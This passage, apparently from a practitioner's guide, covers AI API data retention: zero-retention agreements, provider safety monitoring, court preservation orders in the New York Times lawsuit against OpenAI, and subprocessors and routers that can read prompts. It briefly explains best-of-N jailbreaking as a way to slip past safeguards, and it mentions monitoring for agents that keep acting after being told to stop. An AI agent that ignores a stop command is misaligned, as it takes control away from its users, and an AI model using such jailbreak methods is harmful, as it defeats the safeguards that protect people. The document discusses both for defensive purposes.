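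These tests cover only the copies that the provider lets customers see. The same forum user warned that deleting an object from view doesn't prove that OpenAI has wiped it from its servers. Anthropic acknowledges that a conversation deleted in its chat products disappears from the user's history immediately but may stay in back-end storage for up to 30 days. Customers can't see the abuse-monitoring log, so they can't confirm that the provider deleted a request from it on day 30, that no employee read the request, or that nobody copied it into a training set.

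Customers can use tracking sites to spot changes in the wording of the terms, even small ones. On May 26, 2026, for example, ConductAtlas recorded the removal of the phrase "Services agreement" from the header of OpenAI's business terms. These sites can't detect a change in a provider's practice if the wording stays the same.

OpenAI (2026) reports that it has completed a SOC 2 audit, in which an independent auditor examined its controls for security and confidentiality. A customer can ask for the audit report and check whether it covers the API, the deletion of logs and access by contractors. A good report on those points is evidence that the controls exist and that someone tested them, which makes it considerably better than a statement on a website. But auditors usually test samples, so the report can't show what happened to one company's prompts.

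If a provider breaks its terms and the customer finds out, the customer may have a claim for breach of contract. That may be acceptable for credentials, which the customer can revoke. But no remedy would restore the secrecy of material such as Samsung's yield code, so its owner has to decide whether to rely on a promise it can't check.

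## Checking what a zero-retention agreement covers

An owner who can't rely on a provider to delete prompts after 30 days may ask for zero data retention (ZDR), so that there are no stored prompts to delete. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer it to approved business customers. Anthropic defines ZDR as not storing prompts or responses at rest once the API has returned the response. The provider still has to process the text. The agreement also covers only certain accounts, models and features, so a company with a valid ZDR agreement can still have some of its agent's prompts stored as usual.

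### Approval and scope

Both companies require customers to get their approval. OpenAI also sets conditions and makes the customer responsible for its users' compliance with OpenAI's policies. An administrator then chooses a setting for the whole organisation. Each project can follow that setting, use a different one, or select "None", which turns the control off. If the coding agent from the running example worked in a project set to "None", all 37 requests containing the cloud access key would go into the 30-day log.

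Anthropic approves ZDR for one organisation at a time, so a second organisation under the same account isn't covered automatically. The agreement covers Claude Code when it runs with a commercial organisation's API key, but Claude Code on an Enterprise plan needs separate approval. The agreement never covers consumer plans or the Claude Console, Anthropic's web interface for developers. If a developer pastes a failed prompt into the Console's playground to debug it, that prompt isn't covered. If an agent reaches Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon is the data processor and the customer has to check Amazon's terms instead.

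For customers without a special arrangement, Anthropic's developer documentation refers to the commercial policy, which sets a 30-day retention period. The same page also has an easily misread sentence stating that Anthropic does not retain conversation content by default, except for certain models.

### How Modified Abuse Monitoring differs from ZDR

OpenAI's Modified Abuse Monitoring and Zero Data Retention (ZDR) controls keep the same content out of the abuse-monitoring log. Under Modified Abuse Monitoring, however, OpenAI still saves the response unless the request sets *store* to false. Under ZDR, OpenAI treats *store* as false even when the request sets it to true.

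ZDR and Modified Abuse Monitoring give nearly the same result for a scaffold that always sets *store* to false. With ZDR, though, a developer can't undo the protection by forgetting to set the parameter. Modified Abuse Monitoring suits a company that wants OpenAI to save some responses.

Neither control stops OpenAI from storing data for features that need it, such as uploaded files.

### Features outside the agreement

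OpenAI's main text interfaces, embeddings, audio transcription and some image models are eligible for ZDR. Anthropic's eligible features include ordinary model calls and tools that run on the customer's machines, such as the text editor and command-line tools. An agent that reads files and runs commands locally can therefore stay within either company's agreement.

Updating a tool can take data outside a zero-retention agreement without anyone noticing. The older versions of Anthropic's web search and web fetch tools are eligible for zero retention. Versions dated February 9, 2026 or later filter results by running code on Anthropic's machines, and code execution is not eligible. A developer who updates the tool has to turn the filtering off by setting `allowed_callers` to "direct". Otherwise, the ordinary retention rules apply to any data the filtering handles.

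Under ZDR, Anthropic's API responds normally to a request that uses an ineligible feature, so a successful call is no evidence that the agreement covered it. For accounts set up under HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, the API returns an error for most ineligible features.

### What remains under ZDR

The table covers the ordinary ZDR arrangements, which Anthropic now calls Legacy ZDR.

| What may remain | OpenAI | Anthropic |
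|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier results | ZDR excludes customer content from the log, with no stated exclusion for metadata | Kept to enforce the usage policy |
| Flagged content | Images that may show child sexual abuse, for manual review | Prompts and responses, for up to two years |
| Content kept for legal reasons | The same images, which OpenAI must report | Whatever the law requires |
| Prompt cache | Encrypted tensors on the computing machine, for up to 24 hours | Tensors and hashes in memory, until the cache expires |
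| Output schemas | Classed as system data under the data residency rules | Up to 24 hours after last use |
| Excluded features | Files, batches, stored conversations, hosted agents, vector stores, fine-tuning | Files, batches, code execution, Agent Skills, the connector for remote tool servers, agents hosted by Anthropic |

The exception for flagged content matters most at Anthropic. Anthropic stated in November 2026 that it might keep a flagged session for two years even under a zero-retention agreement, and its December documentation still excludes flagged content from such agreements. If Anthropic flags an agent that tests its company's own defences, the session may contain working passwords and descriptions of unrepaired security holes, so Anthropic could keep some of the most damaging text the company sends.

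Output schemas pose a smaller, avoidable risk. A schema specifies the form of the model's answer and can list permitted values. If a developer puts customers' names in that list, Anthropic caches them separately from the prompt. OpenAI classifies schemas in its rules on where it stores data, so a customer should ask whether OpenAI classifies them the same way under its zero data retention (ZDR) promise.

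ZDR can limit what a court order reaches. During the dispute over a 2025 order to preserve user content, OpenAI told API customers that the demand did not affect ZDR endpoints.

OpenAI may also make particular models ineligible for a customer's ZDR after written notice. Under what it calls Private Retention, it then keeps the content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Under Safety Retention, which it reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, it may keep content that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read that content. A customer approved for ZDR therefore still needs someone to read OpenAI's notices.

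### The 2026 dispute over the most capable models

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of storage for its Mythos-class models on every platform that offered them. These models included Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which is the same underlying model with more safeguards. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explained that some attacks become visible only across many requests. ZDR customers who wanted the new models had to turn on storage for a workspace, a subdivision of their organisation, but could keep ZDR in their other workspaces.

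Anthropic later revised the article and renamed it *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. The June version allowed text to be kept beyond the 30 days if it was part of a safety investigation, while the October version required only a flag from an automated system. The October version also omitted the June statement that review software prevented staff from copying or downloading text. For Bedrock, "your AWS environment" became "AWS". A customer who approved the June wording had fewer written assurances by October, though these edits don't prove that Anthropic changed its practice.

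Anthropic had predicted that customers would dislike the rule, writing in an August risk report that the decision could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. OpenAI instead promised to keep offering ZDR in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on August 19, which also previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. The rollout began in September, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026).

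Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on September 1, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention (ZDR). An early version of EFS followed on November 23. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, reports that the 30-day requirement remained, but customers could now keep the text in their own cloud accounts. Popular AI (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*, had already objected in August that moving the mandatory copy to the customer's cloud would not eliminate it.

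As of December 4, Anthropic's rule covers versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. A customer can accept storage at Anthropic, use these models under EFS ZDR, or obtain express authorisation to use them under Legacy ZDR. A contract that says only "ZDR" is ambiguous, because it could mean either that no copy is stored or that the customer holds a copy for 30 days. Anthropic's application page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, warns that applying for EFS does not guarantee access.

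As of November 6, OpenAI's documentation lists ZDR with Private Safety Processing as available. Customers have to set up their own storage and meet other technical requirements.

### How the new systems work

Both companies already checked each request separately under ZDR. The new systems also compare requests over time, which requires someone to keep them.

With Private Safety Processing, the customer keeps the prompts and responses in storage it controls. OpenAI's automated systems examine related interactions together. If they find a risk, the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it may use to decide whether to act against the account. A customer that thinks the alert is mistaken can investigate with its own records, but it may have to show OpenAI some of the prompts or responses to win an appeal.

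Under EFS, the text goes into the customer's account at Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Jon Turow, who leads Anthropic's safeguards for its most advanced models, told Metz that the cloud service runs Anthropic's software on the stored data in occasional 15-minute scans. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the software looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. The customer gets an alert with details from the transcript. Turow said Anthropic also gets an alert but can't access the related data.

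| Arrangement | Where the text is kept | Who controls the encryption keys | What the provider's staff may receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard rule for Covered Models | With Anthropic, or with Amazon or Google if the customer uses their platforms | Eligible customers can add their own keys | The text, after a flag and through a controlled process |
| EFS with all its options on | The customer's cloud account | The customer | An alert without the text |
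| OpenAI's ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Storage that the customer controls | The customer controls the encrypted storage | The alert's category and severity |
| OpenAI's Private Retention | OpenAI's infrastructure | The customer, according to the August preview | The category and severity, and the text if the law requires review |

The last row needs clarification before a customer signs. In August, OpenAI wrote that its staff would have no copy of the keys for text on its infrastructure. Its later documentation allows human review when the law requires it but doesn't state who could decrypt the text. The customer should ask OpenAI how human review would work if its staff have no keys.

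EFS has separate settings for customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review. A company that turns on only customer-owned storage keeps the text in its own account but has not excluded review by Anthropic's staff. An agent can't use structured outputs with the Covered Models when customer-held keys are on, and it can't submit new batch jobs under EFS ZDR.

A customer that holds the keys can cut off later access to the stored text, but the scanning software must still be able to read that text to find patterns in it. The customer therefore has to trust that the provider's code sends out only the promised alert, even after updates. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on this kind of infrastructure, lists software updates and appeals among its challenges in *Improving Safety with Privacy*.

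A provider can learn about a customer from alerts even if they contain no text. For example, a series of severe cyber alerts from a bank's account would suggest that the bank was testing its defences or that someone had stolen its credentials.

None of these systems hides the prompt from the machine that runs the model. In November 2026, OpenAI began a small test of Private Inference, a product meant to do that. It runs the computation inside isolated hardware and limits access with controls that outsiders can verify. It was still in closed testing at the end of that month, so an owner can't yet rely on it for ordinary work.

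### Why providers want history and customers refuse it

The safety argument for retaining prompts starts with attacks spread across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. If each variation has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. A filter that checks each request separately has to stop all 500, while a system with the history can detect that they are nearly identical and block the account.

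Other attacks don't involve repetition. OpenAI's Aleah Houze gave Axios the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and later asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question might be legitimate by itself. OpenAI also wants to detect agents that keep acting after a user tells them to stop, which may require seeing the whole task.

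Customers benefit from some of this monitoring. Anthropic says that some recent misuse involved stolen credentials belonging to its business customers, and that such theft is hard to spot without watching for abnormal traffic. But neither company's announcement gives figures for how many attacks the stored history revealed that single-request checks had missed, so an owner can't tell from them how much the history helps.

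Customers object that the same history contains their secrets. Many regulated firms must follow rules about who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and approval by Anthropic's review team doesn't satisfy those rules. A firm may also have to notify its own customers and amend their contracts when it adds a company that stores data. Willing reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models for such reasons.

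By September both companies had accepted that detection needs history and that many customers won't let the provider keep it. Their solutions move the history to the customer, which solves the problem of who may see a privileged document better than the problem of stored secrets. Under EFS, if the company in the earlier example used only Covered Models, the 5,550 logged requests containing a key would be in its own cloud account. If an agent's cloud access key could open that account and decrypt the log, anyone who stole the key could read a month of the company's prompts. The log should therefore be in an account that no agent has credentials for.

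Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated firm's own security team also has to staff the alert queue. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storage, reads, writes and outgoing data. These costs are probably minor for a large bank. A small company with nobody to answer an alert at night may get less protection from EFS than from standard storage.

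### State that goes back to the client

A provider can also avoid storing an agent's working state by returning it to the customer's scaffold, which sends it back with the next request. Anthropic does this when it summarises a long conversation on its servers. If the state contains something the customer isn't supposed to read, such as a model's hidden reasoning, the provider may encrypt it with its own key.

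The customer then has to protect the state as carefully as the transcript. A scaffold might write the state to a session file, a debugging log or a backup, none of which the provider's ZDR promise covers. The customer also can't inspect the state, because it is encrypted. If the agent removes the access key from its transcript at call 20, encrypted reasoning from call 10 may still contain the key, and a scanner on the customer's side wouldn't find it.

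A thief who can't decrypt the state may still be able to use it. If the provider accepts it from accounts other than the original, the thief could send it to the same API and ask the model what it contains. The scaffold should delete returned state when the task ends, and the customer should ask how long the provider can decrypt old copies.

### A checklist for judging an agreement

- **Name of the arrangement.** The contract should specify Legacy ZDR or EFS ZDR at Anthropic, and ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring at OpenAI. Ask whether OpenAI has sent any notice of Private Retention or Safety Retention.
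- **The agent's actual account.** Trace each API key to its organisation and project or workspace, and check the setting there. At Anthropic, a harmless request to Claude Fable 5 provides another clue. An error about data retention means the workspace doesn't meet the 30-day rule, while success means that it has storage turned on, uses EFS or has special permission.
- **Endpoints and tools.** List them from captured requests and compare them with the provider's current eligibility table. Repeat this whenever the scaffold or one of its tools changes version.
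- **Backup models.** Check every model the scaffold can switch to, since a covered agent may fall back to a model or provider outside the agreement.
- **Flags.** Ask what triggers one, how long the provider keeps the text, who can read it and whether the customer will hear about it.
- **Text outside the prompt.** Keep secrets and personal data out of output schemas, and find out where the scaffold saves any returned state.
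- **Customer-held logs.** Name the people who can open the storage, confirm that no agent can, and test that deletion works after the required period. Someone also has to answer the alerts.
- **Changes.** Find out who can turn the setting off and how much notice the provider must give before withdrawing it. Decide in advance whether the agent stops or continues under the new terms.
- **Evidence.** Ask for an audit report that covers the ZDR controls, because a settings page shows only what the customer selected.
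- **The worst permitted outcome.** Ask the data's owner whether it would be acceptable for the provider to keep one flagged session for two years and let its staff read it. If not, the agent shouldn't send that data under an agreement that allows this.

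## Allowing for court orders that stop deletion

OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to delete data except where the law requires them to keep it. In May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep data it would normally have deleted, including the prompts of API customers without zero data retention (ZDR). The duty lasted four and a half months, and OpenAI kept much of the data after it ended.

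### Preservation and production

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents and data from the other, a process called discovery. A company in a lawsuit must therefore take reasonable steps to preserve what may be relevant, even if it would normally delete it. Suspending routine deletion this way is called a litigation hold. If the sides disagree about what to preserve, a judge can decide.

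A court can order a company to preserve data (keep it) without ordering the company to produce it (give it to the other side in the lawsuit). A provider that must preserve its customers' prompts has readable copies of them for longer. If it must also produce them, the opposing lawyers and their consultants can read them too. The customers may have no part in the lawsuit and no say in either decision.

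### From a refusal in January to an order in May

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other news publishers followed. They claim that OpenAI trained its models on their articles without permission, and that ChatGPT reproduces articles for people who would otherwise have to pay for them. The second claim made users' conversations potential evidence.

On January 13, 2025, the Times asked the court to make OpenAI preserve all of its users' output. OpenAI called the request "extraordinary" and disproportionate, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pushes Back on NYT Request to Preserve User Output Data* (2025). Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles discovery in the case, refused to order wholesale preservation after a conference on January 22. But she asked OpenAI whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted.

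The publishers renewed their request in May. On May 13, Wang (2025) wrote in *Order* that OpenAI still had not said whether it would set the data aside without a court order. She directed the company, from then on, to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider two days later, and she refused the next day. In that second ruling, *Order* (2025) of May 16, she repeated a hypothetical from the January conference: a user finds a way to get Times articles from ChatGPT without paying, hears about the lawsuit, and asks OpenAI to delete everything. She left open whether the deleted chats differed from the others and whether keeping them was proportionate.

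### The dispute over lost evidence and privacy

The publishers' case depends on sampling, which both sides expected because OpenAI had tens of billions of saved conversations, too many to read. Suppose that users delete a tenth of all conversations, and that a copied article appears in 1 in 1,000 of the deleted ones but only 1 in 10,000 of the saved ones. A sample of the saved ones would suggest a rate of 1 in 10,000, although the true rate across all conversations would be 1.9 in 10,000. Nobody could correct the estimate once OpenAI had deleted the rest.

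On June 3, OpenAI filed an objection with the district judge, Sidney Stein. OpenAI (2025) argued that the publishers had no evidence that anyone was deleting chats to hide copying, and that they had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data would be irrelevant to their claims. Even at that rate, ten billion conversations could contain 600,000 relevant ones. The first argument is stronger, because the publishers needed the deleted chats to differ from the saved ones, and a large number of deletions wouldn't show that.

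On privacy, OpenAI argued that people tell ChatGPT about their relationships, finances and business secrets, and rely on being able to delete what they said. It added that full compliance would require extensive engineering work and be very expensive, though the amounts are blacked out in the public version of the filing. It also accused the publishers of misleading the court by claiming that OpenAI had destroyed data in response to the lawsuit. OpenAI said it had told the Times about its deletion practices in February 2024, and that the Times did not object for ten months.

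The argument about selective deletion made even less sense for the API. OpenAI pointed out that API customers can't ask it to delete particular entries from the 30-day log, so they couldn't hide copying that way. At a hearing on May 27, Judge Wang nevertheless declined to exclude API data from the order, but she endorsed OpenAI's proposal for testing whether deleted chats differed from saved ones. The test would need only a sample of the deleted chats, but she left the whole order in place while the parties worked out the details.

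Judge Stein rejected the objection on June 26. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. A district judge reviewing this kind of order asks only whether it is clearly wrong or contrary to law. His ruling therefore shows that Judge Wang had the authority to issue the order, but another judge might have written a narrower one on the same facts.

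### Which products and dates the order covered

The order's main instruction does not name any products. OpenAI gave its customers a list of products in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), dated June 5, more than three weeks after the order took effect.

| Service | Covered from May 13 to September 26, 2025? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes, including chats that users deleted |
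| ChatGPT Team, since renamed Business | Yes |
| API without ZDR | Yes |
| API endpoints under ZDR | No, because OpenAI does not store the prompts or responses |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | No, as Judge Wang clarified on May 27 |
| ChatGPT Edu | No |

OpenAI's June 3 court filing lists the affected ChatGPT plans as Free, Plus and Pro, but the notice to customers also includes Team. A company that used Team should therefore assume OpenAI kept its chats.

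Setting *store* to false would not have helped an agent that used the API without ZDR, because OpenAI could no longer delete abuse-monitoring logs on its usual schedule.

The parties agreed to end the continuing duty in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which was filed on October 9 and took effect retroactively from September 26. OpenAI could go back to deleting new data as usual, but it had to keep what it had already set aside, except for requests that came from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Customers there got relief only in October, after OpenAI had preserved their data for months.

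OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving data from accounts associated with about 90 internet domains that the publishers had listed, regardless of the user's location. Most of these domains appear to belong to news sites, such as deccanherald.com. A company whose domain is on the list can't rely on the September end date.

The agreement gives no date for deleting the older data. In October 2025, OpenAI described this data as user data from April to September 2025, accessible only to a small legal and security team. The data begins before the order, probably because data from mid-April was just reaching the end of its 30-day retention period when the order arrived.

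The company in the earlier example makes 10,000 model calls a day and normally has about 300,000 requests in OpenAI's log. If OpenAI had preserved everything from April 13, the log would have held 1.66 million requests by September 26 (166 days × 10,000), and the number containing a key would have risen from 5,550 to 30,710.

### The sample of 20 million conversations

The parties also fought over which conversations OpenAI had to produce. According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), the Times first demanded 1.4 billion. OpenAI then proposed a sample of 20 million (Lee, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, 2026). It drew the sample at random from consumer ChatGPT conversations between December 2022 and November 2024. The sample excluded data from API customers and the business versions of ChatGPT, as well as anything users wrote in the summer of 2025.

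OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, such as those that might include text from a Times article. The publishers wanted the whole sample, and Judge Wang agreed with them. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025), an objection filed on November 24, said the publishers had conceded that more than 99.99% of the conversations were unrelated to their claims about copied output, which leaves fewer than 2,000 relevant ones. A search might find most of those, but it could miss loose paraphrases, and the publishers would have to trust the company they were suing to run it properly.

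The Times replied that no user's privacy was at risk, because OpenAI would anonymise the chats and a protective order would restrict their use, according to Fox News' *OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy*. OpenAI said its process would remove passwords as well as personal details. This should protect many credentials, but is less likely to protect something like Samsung's yield code, which contains no names or passwords and looks much like other code.

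Judge Wang also ordered OpenAI to give the same 20 million conversations to the plaintiffs in a related class action. OpenAI objected to that order too, in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) of December 10. Once a provider has prepared a set of conversations for one opponent, other opponents have a reason to ask for it.

Judge Stein upheld the production orders for the news cases on January 5, 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that Judge Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the material. The ruling also rejected OpenAI's proposal to search the sample first, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026).

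The publishers alleged that OpenAI had replaced millions of the selected conversations with others, apparently because it had deleted the originals, and that it had blacked out web addresses from the publishers' own sites. MediaPost's *Publishers Ask Judge To Sanction OpenAI* also reports their complaint that OpenAI had "destroyed virtually all of its API logs". If that is true, it is reassuring for API customers, because it suggests that OpenAI had been deleting logs as it promised.

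On July 9, 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) moved for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of misrepresenting its ability to search its training data. They also said OpenAI had concealed large collections of chats that were already anonymised and searchable, which led them to accept the sample of 20 million. The motion relies on an OpenAI employee's testimony, most of which is blacked out in the public record, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so outsiders can't judge how well it supports the accusations.

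The publishers asked for legal fees and other penalties, and also alleged that OpenAI had deleted billions of relevant chats or made them unsearchable (CADE Project, *New York Times-led group seeks sanctions against OpenAI in copyright case*, 2026). On August 14, OpenAI denied that it had violated a preservation order or misrepresented what it could search. One possible sanction would stop OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations in its defence (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). As of November 2, the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which could decide issues in the case without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

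### Does text given to an AI service stay privileged?

Some documents are normally safe from discovery. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects material prepared for a lawsuit. An agent that summarises a company's legal files may send both kinds to a provider, and an opponent could argue that the company gave up the protection by sharing them.

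In *United States v. Heppner*, decided in February 2026, the defendant had used Anthropic's Claude on his own initiative to work on his defence, and later shared the results with his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan found no attorney-client privilege, because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data to others, including the authorities. He also refused work-product protection because Heppner's lawyers had not directed the work.

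The ruling concerned a consumer service, so it does not establish that all AI use destroys privilege. Rakoff suggested that the analysis might differ if a lawyer had told the client to use the tool. He did not have to decide whether privilege survives when a law firm's agent sends a privileged memo through a business API whose terms promise confidentiality. Prosecutors obtained the documents by searching Heppner's property, so deletion by Anthropic would not have protected him.

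A Michigan federal court reached a different result that month in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a civil case in which the plaintiff represented herself. The magistrate judge ruled that her work with ChatGPT was protected as work product. He reasoned that a person gives up that protection by disclosing material to an opponent, or in a way that makes an opponent likely to get it, and that using a software tool does neither.

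The two results conflict less than they seem to. Attorney-client privilege depends on confidentiality, so sharing text with an outside company can endanger it, while work-product protection usually survives disclosure to someone who isn't an opponent. Heppner's work-product claim failed for a separate reason, the lack of direction from his lawyers. Neither decision binds other federal judges. For now, a company should let agents process legal files only if its lawyers have approved the purpose and the provider's confidentiality terms, and it should record that approval.

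### Planning for the next order

A provider can keep a promise to delete data only while the law permits the deletion. The owner of a class of data should therefore treat 30 days as the usual storage period and ask what would happen if the provider had to keep everything for years. For a cloud access key, this would be tolerable because the company can revoke the key. It may be acceptable for ordinary source code too, since a hold doesn't by itself give anyone outside the provider access. Customer records are harder, because a hold could make the company break any promise it has made to its own customers to delete their data by a certain date.

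A court order can't preserve data that a provider never stored, which is why the 2025 order didn't affect ZDR endpoints. ZDR is therefore a stronger protection than a short retention period. However, a court could still order a provider to start storing future prompts, and a customer would need to hear about the order quickly to stop its agents in time. ZDR also doesn't protect anything outside the agreement, such as an uploaded file or a flagged session.

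A company should therefore ask for a contract term requiring the provider to notify it promptly of any legal hold affecting its data, unless the law forbids it. Notice would give the company time to switch providers or stop sending sensitive classes of data, but probably wouldn't enable it to fight the order. In the OpenAI case, one outsider tried to join to object to the preservation order, and the court refused on procedural grounds.

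If prompts are kept in the customer's own cloud account, a litigant who wants the logs would probably demand them from the customer. The customer could then object on its own behalf, but it would also have to carry out the hold. A later order might cover Enterprise and Edu customers, whom the 2025 order spared. According to the publishers, OpenAI says it doesn't have "possession, custody, or control" of Enterprise logs, which is the usual test for what a party must produce, but a court could disagree.

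The company may also become a party to a lawsuit, and the transcripts its scaffolds keep on its own machines can be evidence even if the provider stored nothing. In *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, Maatman, Donoho and Ryan expect more orders like OpenAI's. They are lawyers who advise companies on such matters, and one case is weak evidence for a forecast, but their practical advice is sound. A company should know where its prompts and outputs are, and be able to pause deletion for one user, region or product. Otherwise, it might have to keep every agent's transcripts, including any secrets in them, because of a dispute about a single project.

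## Tracing the routers, cloud hosts and subprocessors on the route

A customer can ask for notice of a legal hold only from companies it knows about. A request's route is the chain of companies between the customer and the machine that runs the model. The route's audience is everyone technically able to read the request along the way, including the customer. The customer can find some of the companies on a route in contracts and others in software settings, but on some routes it can't find them all.

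### Controllers, processors and subprocessors

Under European data protection law, the controller decides why and how to use personal data, a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf, and a subprocessor is a company the processor engages to help. When the coding agent from the running example sends a customer record to OpenAI, the company using the agent is normally the controller and OpenAI the processor. Microsoft, which supplies some of OpenAI's computing, is a subprocessor.

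ConductAtlas notes that Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation requires a processor to get the controller's authorisation before engaging a subprocessor and to announce changes. The customer often authorises the whole list by signing the contract. Under OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2024), the customer consents to every company on a published list, and OpenAI promises to email changes to customers who subscribe. A customer who doesn't subscribe may have to reread the list to find out about a new company.

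An access key isn't usually personal data, but it travels in the same requests as the customer record, so the list matters for both.

### Reading OpenAI's list

OpenAI's *Sub-processor list*, updated June 2, 2026, has 19 outside companies, 17 of them for the API. The purpose listed for each company is the best clue to whether it handles prompts. The last column below combines the list's notes with what each purpose implies.

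| Purpose | Companies | What they may receive from an API customer |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Cerebras | Prompts and responses that OpenAI processes or stores on their machines |
| Content delivery | Cloudflare | Requests on their way to OpenAI |
| Data warehousing and infrastructure management | Snowflake, Confluent | Customer data, except under zero data retention (ZDR) |
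| Moderation | TaskUs, Accenture, Cinder | Samples of content that OpenAI's models have flagged |
| Customer support | Intercom, Salesforce, Pylon Labs, TaskUs, Accenture | Whatever the customer shares in a support case |
| Moving data between systems | Fivetran | Data from the older Assistants interface |
| User authentication | Okta | Login details |

The list doesn't show which of the six cloud companies handled a particular request, so a complete account of who may have received it has to include all six. One of them is Google, so a company that rejected the Gemini API because of its terms could still have prompts on Google's machines, although Google would be handling them for OpenAI and not under the Gemini terms.

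Zero data retention (ZDR) removes three subprocessors from the route: Snowflake, Confluent and Cinder, which supplies the moderation platform. OpenAI doesn't mark TaskUs or Accenture as removed under ZDR, perhaps because they also provide support. A ZDR customer should ask whether moderators at those two companies can still receive flagged text.

The entries also change. OpenAI's *Sub-processor List* (2025), effective April 2025, listed 16 countries where Microsoft could process data. By June 2026, there were 23.

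### What Mixpanel received

Some companies learn about a customer without receiving any prompts. Mixpanel, an analytics company, measured how people used platform.openai.com, the website where developers manage their API accounts. An attacker got into Mixpanel's systems with a phishing text message and exported a dataset in November 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025).

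According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the dataset may have contained names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser and operating system details, referring websites, and user or organisation IDs. OpenAI said the breach exposed no prompts, responses, API usage data, passwords or API keys. In December, it clarified that the breach had also affected some ChatGPT users, but it didn't change its description of the data.

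This is OpenAI's own account, but it is consistent with Mixpanel's role. Mixpanel was measuring the website, and an agent's prompts don't pass through the website because the agent sends them to the API.

Account data can still help an attacker reach prompts. An attacker who knows which employee manages a company's API account can send that person a convincing phishing email, and a stolen login might give access to stored conversations. OpenAI warned its users about phishing and stopped using Mixpanel. OpenAI's subprocessor list covers only "Customer Data", as its contract defines the term, so a company that receives only account data may not appear there.

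### One model, several data processors

The seller can change who the processor is, even when the model stays the same. Anthropic divides its offerings as follows.

| How the customer buys Claude | Data processor | Where to ask about ZDR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon |
| Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Anthropic | Anthropic |
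| Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | Google |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic, whose list of what ZDR covers omits Foundry |

A team that says it uses "Claude on AWS" could mean either of two products, which have different data processors. The data's owner needs the exact product name and should check it against the address the agent calls.

Companies other than the named processor may also be technically able to read the text. Anthropic is the processor for Foundry, but one version is hosted by Anthropic and another on Microsoft's Azure cloud. For the Azure version, the list of possible readers should also include Microsoft, unless Microsoft can show that its staff and systems have no access to the plaintext.

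### Why a router can read the whole prompt

A router accepts requests at one address and forwards each one to a host that runs the model. According to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), developers use routers to manage keys, cut costs, switch between models and keep working when one provider fails.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the scaffold's TLS connection ends at the router, which decrypts the request and checks the customer's key. The router then picks a provider account from a pool, attaches that account's key, and sends the request over a second encrypted connection. Because TLS encrypts the key and the prompt together, an ordinary router can't replace the key without also decrypting the prompt. Between the two connections, it holds the whole prompt in plaintext, including tool results and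 any credentials in them.

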